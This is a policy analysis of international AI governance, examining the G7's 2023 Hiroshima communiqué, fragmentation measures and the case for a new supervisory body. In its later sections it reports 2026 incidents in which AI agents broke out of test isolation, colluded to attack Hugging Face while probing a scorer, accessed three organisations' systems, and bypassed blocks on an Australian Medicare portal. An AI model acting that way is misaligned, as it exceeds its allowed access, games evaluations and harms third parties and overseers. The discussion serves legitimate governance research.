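# Gaps and fragmentation in global technology governance, and whether existing international forums can supervise AI development

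## What the G7 said in 2023, and the argument built on it

Global technology governance is the loose collection of treaties, technical standards, organisations and regular meetings that governments use to try to steer technologies whose effects cross borders. Companies and civil society groups often take part. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its newer subjects, and no single organisation is in charge of it. The United Nations, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly wealthy democracies that works on economic policy) and the Group of Seven (G7) each deal with some part. People disagree about whether any of these could supervise the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or whether states would need to create a new body.

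On 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders wrote in paragraph 38 of their *Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace", and that it was important to look for gaps. How much official backing this gives to a new body depends on what kind of group the G7 is and on what else the leaders wrote in the paragraph.

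### The G7

The heads of state and government of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet once a year as the G7. The European Union participates fully but is not counted among the seven and never holds the presidency. Six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, France, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over its annexation of Crimea. China is not a member. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven economies totaled about $55 trillion in 2025, or about 45 percent of the world economy.

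Despite that weight, the G7 is barely an organisation. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), published during France's presidency, says the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)* notes that it also has no founding treaty, permanent offices or staff. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and supplies the resources. The leaders' decisions are not legally binding, though the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* adds that many other countries and international organisations look to those decisions because of the members' combined influence.

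So the G7 cannot order a company to do anything, but each member can under its own law. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US government cited national security and ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice, so one member's order also affected the other six. This happened days before that year's G7 summit in Évian, France, where access to such models was on the agenda.

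A forum without legal powers can still create institutions. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with helping to set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes the international standards against money laundering, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. G7 leaders know how to ask for a new institution when they want one, and this matters when interpreting what they wrote at Hiroshima.

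### Paragraph 38

The communiqué is long and covers subjects as varied as Ukraine, food security and plastic pollution. Paragraph 38 is the first of two under the heading "Digital". In it, the leaders first said that technological change "has been strengthening societies and economies", then that governance had "not necessarily" kept pace. They affirmed the importance of identifying "potential gaps and fragmentation in global technology governance". A gap here is a necessary task that no rule or body covers. Fragmentation means that several rules or bodies cover the same matter without a common plan or hierarchy. The leaders gave no example of either, and by writing "potential" they allowed that there might be little of either to find.

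The adverb is weak evidence of what the governments thought, because all seven had to agree on the wording, and agreed wording tends to be cautious. Some may well have thought the gaps large and obvious. But the G7 paragraph does not establish that gaps exist, so anyone making that claim needs other evidence.

The paragraph is also not specifically about advanced AI. The leaders mentioned AI in the same sentence as quantum information science, "other emerging technologies" and immersive technologies such as metaverses (shared virtual worlds). In that sentence, they wanted to keep the governance of "the digital economy" up to date, in line with values that include fairness, privacy and protection from online harassment. When they discussed AI on its own, they focused on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They did not single out the most capable models or the companies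 that make them.

Oddly, the G7 called most explicitly for a global approach when it discussed the metaverse. It wrote that the governance, public safety and human rights challenges of virtual worlds "should be addressed at the global level". For AI, it stressed "the importance of international discussions" and accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". It also asked for interoperability between AI governance frameworks, meaning that different countries' rules should work together without having to be the same. This request suggests that the G7 expected several frameworks to continue to exist.

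The leaders wanted to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", and they told the relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group, for discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative whose launch the G7 had supported in 2020. The leaders encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the impact of policy developments, and GPAI to run practical projects. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics for the discussions. They did not write in the paragraph that the OECD, GPAI or any other body lacked the authority to deal with AI, and they did not propose a supervisor.

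Two other passages in the same communiqué make this omission look deliberate, or at least avoidable. In paragraph 8, the leaders said that "effective monitoring, regulation and oversight" of crypto-assets was critical, and in paragraph 39 they endorsed a new body for cross-border data flows. The G7's digital ministers had met at Takasaki three weeks before the summit. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they recognised "potential gaps in international governance" of data flows, concluded that there was "a need for a new mechanism", and backed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership to provide it. For generative AI, they planned "future G7 discussions". They also wrote that governance of digital technologies in general needed to become "more distributed", which fits poorly with the idea of one central overseer.

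Press accounts varied in how closely they followed the leaders' text. Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* accurately reported that the leaders would launch discussions and set up a working group. By 1 June, *G7, Generative AI and the 'Hiroshima AI process'* (Yao, 2023) described the G7 as calling for "global cooperation to regulate generative AI", and the headline of Neowin's *G7 leaders unite to regulate generative AI globally under the 'Hiroshima Process'* (2023) went further. The host government's summary, in *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says the leaders stressed "the importance of global governance for emerging technologies". This is slightly firmer than the leaders' own wording, although the tasks the summary lists for ministers again consist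 of discussions.

Japan's communications minister announced that G7 officials would hold a first working-level meeting on 30 May (Malaysiakini, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*). On 7 September the ministers endorsed a stocktaking prepared by the OECD (G7, 2023). The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire about the opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the first half of that year. It does not inventory what each international body may do, or where none may act. By 30 October the leaders had welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers (G7, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023).

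### The argument for a new body

Others have argued for much more. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an international agency in the month of the Hiroshima summit. The Elders, a group of independent world leaders, want a "new global architecture" that draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that "the present arrangements are insufficient" and ask for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

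These proposals differ in detail, but the arguments that would justify an international supervisor share a basic structure. Explaining it requires a few definitions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is not one today. A small number of companies make these models. Supervision, or oversight, is continuing examination of what those companies do, by a body that can obtain information, judge it against a standard and cause something to happen as a result. A single test or an annual discussion does not amount to supervision. A forum is any standing or recurring international body or meeting in which states deal with AI, such as the G7 or a UN agency.

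A mandate is the legal or political authority that states have given a body, including whom it covers and for what purposes. Facilities are the staff, computing power, secure premises and access to models that a body needs to examine AI systems. A body can have one without the other. For example, a regulator could have the right to demand a model but no staff able to test it, or a well-equipped laboratory could have no authority to make companies cooperate.

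With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The development of frontier AI needs supervision across borders.
2. Such supervision needs both a mandate and facilities.
3. No existing forum has both.
4. No existing forum can acquire both in time.

Therefore states need to found a new body.

Chesterman and Hall make most of the points in this argument, though they do not set it out this way. The firms, models and harms are transnational while national rules diverge, which is a reason for the first premise. They also say that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority", which is a complaint about mandate, and that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully, which is a complaint about facilities. Their worry about speed falls under the fourth premise and helps define "in time", since they want the institutions in place before the first AI crisis.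 The agency they describe would maintain an evidence base, support common standards and offer a trusted place to share information about risks, but it would not license every model. It is not clear whether it would supervise anyone, in the sense of being able to make something happen after a bad result.

Beyond its four premises, the argument assumes that a new body could get a mandate and facilities sooner than an existing one, although much the same governments would have to agree in either case. Chesterman and Hall see this difficulty and would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for the United States and China. That would be quicker, but a body without those two countries would have little authority over most of the companies it was meant to supervise.

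The other assumption is that one forum must have both the mandate and the facilities. If national institutes tested the models and a separate authority acted on the results, supervision might still happen. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* leans towards this view. It calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature" and describes the present decentralised efforts as the best fit for a technology that changes so fast.

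Another, more sweeping objection comes from one of several schools of thought described in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. It holds that much of international law consists of broad principles that apply to any technology, so AI is already adequately regulated and existing norms only need to be extended and clarified. Someone who holds this view would reject the argument's assumption that there is a gap in regulation. The position is harder to defend for supervision than for law in general, because a principle can apply to a company's conduct even if nobody can examine that conduct.

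### What paragraph 38 lends to the argument

The G7 leaders' words give some support to part of the first premise. The leaders treated AI governance as a common problem for states and conceded that international efforts might be lagging. They did not give the main reason for the premise, which is that a highly capable system can be "trained in one country, deployed in another", and do its damage in a third (Shamir, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). They asked for discussion, standards and cooperation with technology companies, all of which fall short of supervision.

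On what a supervisor would need, the second premise, the paragraph has nothing to offer.

The G7 leaders' sentence does not establish the third premise, although it is especially easy to over-read here because "gaps" sounds like missing authority. The leaders raised only the possibility of gaps, across digital technology as a whole, and did not examine any forum's powers. If no forum has both a mandate over frontier developers and the facilities to examine their models, that is a governance gap. The premise may still be true, but establishing it requires checking each forum's powers and resources.

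The leaders' conduct is weak evidence against the claim that existing forums cannot acquire what they lack in time. They gave the new work to existing bodies, and did so again in June 2026. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which mentions frontier models by name, passes the matter to finance ministers, central bank governors and the group's cyber experts for discussion and information sharing. The evidence is weak because governments often prefer the bodies they have for reasons of cost and habit, and giving a forum a task does not equip it to carry it out.

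The other half of the leaders' phrase, fragmentation, appears in none of the four premises. Someone who thinks AI governance is badly fragmented could conclude that there are already too many bodies and that founding another might make things worse. The organisers of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 came close to this view. Their website, as quoted by Brookings, called the current governance of AI "piecemeal" and added that "one single governance initiative is not the answer". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation whatever governments do. A gap is at least a reason to want something that does not yet exist, while fragmentation might call for a new body, a merger of old ones, or only better coordination among them. The G7 leaders used both words without choosing between them.

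## Gaps and fragmentation: what each means and how each has been measured

A governance gap can be mundane. Chesterman points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. Lawmakers therefore have to amend it before ships without crews can share the same waters. Until they do, nobody is doing the necessary job of setting rules for a new kind of ship.

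Technical standards for AI have the opposite problem, fragmentation. Four organisations write many of them: the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts 3 AI standards from these organisations in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Yet the four have no agreed definitions of basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. A company that wants to call its system safe can choose from many standards, so two companies that make the same claim may have met quite different ones.

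Gaps and fragmentation can occur together. Dozens of bodies could publish principles for frontier developers while none of them inspects a model. If those bodies merged their principles into a single text, they would end the fragmentation, but still nobody would inspect the models. If states instead appointed an inspector and changed nothing else, they would fill the gap, but the inspector would have to choose one of the rival definitions of safety or write another. Fixing one problem can even worsen the other, since creating a new body adds to the fragmentation, and merging old ones might abolish the only body doing some necessary task.

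### The regime complex

Political scientists call a fragmented system of governance a "regime complex." *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines this as a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical" institutions that govern one issue. Different groups of states create the agreements in different forums, the rules overlap, and nobody has settled which rule applies when two conflict.

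Their example is the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history, states treated these as a common heritage, and anyone could take a few seeds or a clipping. Then plant breeding and biotechnology made them valuable. By the 1990s, governments regarded wild genetic resources as sovereign property, much like oil, and gave companies patents and similar rights over the products they derived from them. No single negotiation produced this change. Raustiala and Victor trace it through national law and five international regimes:

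- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders;
- two agreements negotiated at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization;
- a network of crop research centres with large seed collections;
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property;
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

If a company develops a cancer drug from a rainforest flower, the trade agreement sets minimum standards for protecting its patent. The biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits with others, which developing countries wanted to make compulsory. There is no agreed answer about which agreement takes precedence.

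Raustiala and Victor expected four things to happen in such a setting. Existing rules limit what negotiators can put into new ones. States choose whichever forum suits them best. Inconsistencies build up where regimes meet, and diplomats try to contain them with savings clauses, which mark off one agreement from another. And because states cannot coordinate detailed rules across so many negotiations, they adopt broad wording and work out its meaning as they apply it. Much of this will be familiar to readers of G7 communiqués on AI. In the plant case, states reached a broad consensus in the late 1990s without putting any institution in charge, although it took decades and some of the conflicts persisted.

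The original definition of a regime complex requires that no institution rank above the others, though Chesterman notes that scholars have since debated whether this belongs in the definition. The definition does not require the institutions to cover every task between them. The plant regimes included research centres that stored the seeds, so a regime complex can contain a body that does practical work as well as bodies that write rules. Calling AI governance a regime complex therefore leaves open whether anyone inspects frontier models.

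The idea may also fit only part of AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts it for commercial AI, where standards bodies, the EU's AI Act, corporate ethics boards and an American risk management framework overlap. But it describes strategic and military AI as a contest between rivals with incompatible aims, who are not managing a shared problem. Its examples are NATO programmes against Chinese ones, and American controls on chip exports against a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency. That seems right for weapons programmes. Frontier models are harder to classify, because the same model can be a commercial product and a security concern. The US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic suspend two commercial models, for example, cited national security.

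### What the UN's advisers counted

The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), finds a "global governance deficit" and divides it into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

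They measured representation by checking which states were party to each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD's AI principles (2019), the G20's AI principles (2019), the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). A state counted as a party if it had itself endorsed the relevant document; belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

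| Number of the seven initiatives | States party to that many |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The seven states at the top are the members of the G7. This partly reflects which initiatives the Advisory Body sampled. One of the seven is a G7 statement, so no state outside the G7 could have scored seven out of seven. If the Advisory Body had instead sampled a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, the top row would have been different.

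The count of 118 states at the bottom is more reliable. It includes 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. These states are outside the selective clubs but not outside AI governance altogether, because the sample excludes regional initiatives and three UN texts that the Advisory Body treated as exceptions: two General Assembly resolutions and a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

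The same table also gives a rough measure of overlap. Adding up the rows gives 54 states that belonged to two or more of the seven initiatives, and so had endorsed, or were helping to draft, at least two documents about the same technology. The count does not show whether those documents conflict.

The table is weak evidence about supervision because six of the seven initiatives are principles, statements or declarations, and the seventh was a group still drafting a treaty. The United States was party to all seven, yet none of them gave an international body the right to examine a model in California. If all 118 absent states had joined all seven, they would have closed the representation gap without placing any new limits on developers.

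The Advisory Body's "coordination gaps" are what most people would call fragmentation. Its members feared that separate initiatives would split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes", and they found no global mechanism through which all the standards bodies, research initiatives or training programmes could coordinate. They found a similar problem inside the UN. Of a selection of 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI in fields such as labour, trade and human rights, 23 are binding, but none of the 27 was written for AI. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, and none is binding. The result could be gaps in the ordinary sense as well as overlap, because there may be no binding rule at all where an older treaty does not extend far enough.

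Of the Advisory Body's three gaps, the implementation gap is the closest to a gap in supervision. The Advisory Body wanted follow-up so that commitments would lead to results, and it complained that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". But it did not count how many commitments had been kept or broken, or how many bodies were able to check. It named peer pressure and peer learning as two ways to encourage accountability, and much of its discussion concerns countries that lack the talent, computing power and money to use AI. Citing the three gaps as proof that no body can supervise frontier developers attributes to the Advisory Body a finding it did not make.

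### Counting and coding institutions

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists had paid more attention to AI's applications than to the emerging architecture of global regulation. Lewin Schmitt's earlier article, *Mapping global AI governance*, sorted initiatives into a two-by-two matrix by who was driving them and whether they worked inside the existing governance architecture. The matrix helps readers navigate the initiatives, but it does not measure much.

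In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, the political scientist Johannes Geith sets out four dimensions of a regime complex and maps international AI institutions along them from 2015 to 2024. The dimensions are, roughly, scale (how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ), density (how closely they overlap) and hierarchy (whether any of them ranks above the rest). In a 2025 article with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, he coded more than a hundred institutions. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as a field without a hierarchy, concentrated in Europe and "only weakly differentiated by function".

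That is good evidence of fragmentation. If more than a hundred institutions do broadly similar things and none of them is in charge, the definition is close to being met. Weak differentiation might also hint at a gap, because bodies that all do much the same work could leave other work undone. Evidence of a gap would require naming the neglected work and showing that none of these institutions does it. Geith has continued the mapping in *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), which compares AI with other issues that cross borders.

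Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a much smaller sample and asked what the institutions value. Their preprint of June 2026 codes fifteen instruments and institutions, including an organisation that China has proposed. Each case had to be international, carry at least one explicit commitment on AI governance, and be among the most prominent of its kind. The coders read the public documents and gave each case 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principle. They then combined five of these in an index:

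orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a document leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The G7's Hiroshima process scores −1.5. The coders could have given it full marks for rights and safety and half a mark for one of the other three principles (0.5 − 2), or 1.5 for rights and safety together and nothing for the other three (0 − 1.5). The BRICS leaders' statement on AI scores +2.0, which could be 3 − 1, 2.5 − 0.5 or 2 − 0. The published table has only the totals, so it does not show whether the BRICS statement gives safety real weight or ignores it.

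The scale is also lopsided, with three principles on one side and two on the other. A document that stressed all five as strongly as possible would score 3 − 2, or +1, and would appear to lean towards sovereignty and development only because that side has more principles. UNESCO's recommendation scores exactly +1.0, which may reflect a real leaning or just this imbalance.

Guey and colleagues also scored each case's breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (open to every state). They scored formalisation from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a defined membership, voting rules, a budget, a secretariat and a published charter.

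| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
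| Guide by ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional body | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
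| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All eight cases that the preprint classes as Western or like-minded have negative scores, and none of the other seven does. Some split was likely with only fifteen cases, chosen to represent different camps. Still, a split this clean suggests that the differences concern what AI governance is for, which would be harder to reconcile than mismatched definitions.

The last two columns also show that the most formalised institutions tend to cover the fewest countries. Every case that scores 4 or 5 for formalisation has a breadth of 0.50 or less, and none of the four cases open to all states scores above 3 for formalisation.

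Some individual scores look doubtful. The G7 process gets 3 for formalisation, although the G7 has neither a permanent secretariat nor resources of its own. It has a defined membership, and the coders may have counted its code of conduct as a charter, but a third point is hard to justify unless they also counted help from the OECD. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable readers may score cases differently, and they have not yet formally tested whether independent coders would agree. They also compare founding declarations, which tend to be broad, with finished laws, which are specific. An orientation score is best read as accurate to within about half a point, which is enough to distinguish the G7 from BRICS but not to rank the G7 against the OECD.

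### When different rules do the same job

All these measures record that institutions exist and differ, but this isn't enough to show fragmentation, because two bodies with different rules may still produce compatible results. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) calls this "functional equivalence". It found Asia-Pacific countries using regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials supervised by a regulator), Southeast Asian countries requiring safeguards in algorithms, and the African Union pursuing representative datasets, all to make AI fair. A measure that classifies regimes by form would count three here, although their shared purpose might make them one.

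The point is a good warning to people who count documents, but it is less persuasive as a general reassurance. A representative dataset and a sandbox guard against different failures, so a regulator who has one may still want the other.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports on an April 2026 meeting where officials and experts raised a similar doubt. They discussed a draft study that sorts policy instruments into layers, from the most abstract to the most concrete, and finds that the number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The participants broadly agreed that this growth was not in itself the problem. One of them distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. They thought that most divergence was in language and infrastructure,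 and that the underlying goals were largely shared.

That last opinion is hard to reconcile with the Guey index, where the differences are in goals. Most likely, the two groups were looking at different institutions. Participants at the meeting cited as models the OECD's principles, the G7's code and the American risk management framework, among others. The first two are on the same side of the Guey table, and the third would probably be there too. A company that complies with one such framework may largely satisfy the others. Participants suggested maps to show companies where this is so, but they do not seem to have proposed one between the EU AI Act and the BRICS statement.

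The evidence for fragmentation is fairly strong, though how much harm it does is a separate question. A great many institutions overlap, and none of them is in charge. The differences between the Western bodies and the rest seem deep, but some of the apparent fragmentation among the Western bodies may only be differences in paperwork.

### Looking for a gap in supervision

The evidence for a gap in the supervision of frontier AI is thinner, because none of these researchers set out to measure one and none of their measures records a power to inspect. The UN table records who endorsed a text, and Geith's four dimensions describe how institutions relate to one another. The formalisation score counts whether a body has a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a list of members, so a chess federation with all five would score 5 out of 5. In the Guey table, the OECD's AI principles,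 which are a text, score 4, while the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include national bodies that evaluate advanced models, scores 3.

The UN table and the Guey scores for breadth also focus on member states, but a supervisor of frontier AI would mostly examine companies. Chesterman argues that the design of institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Counting the states in a forum does not show whether it can affect any of those decisions.

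He does identify a gap, but he argues for it and offers no count. In his view, existing human rights norms and product liability law can deal with bias and much of safety if somebody applies them. He sees the real deficit as the absence of "red lines", above all against AI that people could neither control nor contain. If he is right, both a rule and a supervisor are missing, and a supervisor appointed now would have no agreed limit to enforce. In a footnote, the UN's advisers wrote that red lines would be enforceable only if they were globally accepted and compliance was monitored.

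The same advisers showed one way to measure a gap properly when they examined funding for AI capacity in poorer countries. They cited indicative estimates that a basic capacity would require $350 million to $1 billion a year, then looked at existing funds. One of these, the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development goals of every kind, received $57.7 million in 2023, and its stream for digital transformation had paid for a single project of $250,000. They concluded that no global fund had both the scale and the mandate to meet the need. A comparable test for frontier AI would first establish what a supervisor needs, then check whether each forum has it.

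## Why supervise AI development, and why across borders

The argument for a new body starts from the premise that frontier AI development needs supervision across borders. This premise combines two claims. The first is that a model can cause harm while its developer is still building or testing it, so a regulator who waits for the finished product acts too late. The second is that if each state supervises only its own developers, people elsewhere remain exposed to harm. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that the US government should deal with the problem alone.

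### Harm before release

Regulators of many products can wait until a product is ready for sale, because a design for a car, for example, cannot injure anyone. But drug trials can injure participants, so governments supervise trials as well as sales. AI development now looks more like drug development. Companies test their models partly by letting them act as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. If the test environment has a security flaw, the model can get into other people's systems before the company has sold it to anyone.

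In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave access to investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

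OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. No rule about released products would have covered that model. The models were also running with reduced safeguards. Testers often have to weaken safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a model may well be more dangerous during testing than after release.

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). These cases are slightly weaker evidence about timing,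 since companies also evaluate models that are already on sale.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The damage so far makes only a thin case for supervision, and expecting much worse from later models is extrapolation. But the incidents do show that outsiders are badly placed to notice them. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), but it did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed anything (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026). The developers hold the best records of what their agents did, so a government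 that wants to know must either see those records or rely on the developer to review them and report what it finds.

That is good support for the claim about timing, but much weaker support for the claim about geography. In July an American developer's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is also a US company, so in principle American authorities could have handled the whole case.

### The Medicare breach by date

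A case from the previous month did cross a border. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

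Two months after the Australian government announced the breach, it presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, with times given in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
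| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge, see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out |

Press reports usually put OpenAI's delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

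For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face attack. A law requiring companies to report what they know would not have shortened this period. Someone at OpenAI or acting for a government would have had to examine the records sooner.

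For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell Australia. A duty to notify could have shortened this part of the delay. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, adds that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notification. OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", and that the six reports published with it on 16 September did not include the Medicare breach.

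Australia was itself responsible for the last nine days of the delay, and no foreign supervisor would have fixed that. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, rated the incident "low" in impact and told the AI Safety Institute only after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had done so.

According to the documents, the security chief at Services Australia wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". His reasons were understandable, but if another government had run a similar portal with a similar flaw, neither OpenAI nor Australia would have been quick to warn it.

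### What a duty to notify would change

Nuclear law has had a rule for accidents of this kind since 1986. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April that year, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before it did. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly provide whatever information would help them limit the harm. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

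An equivalent rule for AI would have given Australia a claim to early warning, which it did not have in 2026, and a better way to receive warnings than an inbox that staff checked once a day. But applying the rule to AI has several problems.

The convention binds states, and OpenAI is a company. Under a similar convention for AI, the US government would have had to notify Australia, but it could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it. An international duty to notify therefore needs a national duty for developers to notify their governments.

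The threshold would also be hard to set. The nuclear rule covers releases that could matter for another state's safety, and a comparable rule for AI might not cover a breach that Australia's own staff rated low-impact. If negotiators set the threshold low enough to cover it, governments might receive many trivial reports.

Anyone with a detector can measure fallout, as the Swedes showed, so the nuclear convention can rely partly on neighbours to expose a state that keeps quiet. In the 2026 cases, however, three of the five organisations did not notice that an AI agent had broken in, so a version for AI would have to rely much more on the developer's own monitoring. The nuclear convention has no inspections or penalties that could serve as a model for checking that monitoring.

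The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than the first premise, which is that states plausibly need an agreed deadline and channel for warning one another about AI incidents. Such an arrangement would fall far short of supervision. The 54 days in which nobody knew are a better argument for supervision, but they don't show whether the supervisor has to be international.

### An American order with effects abroad

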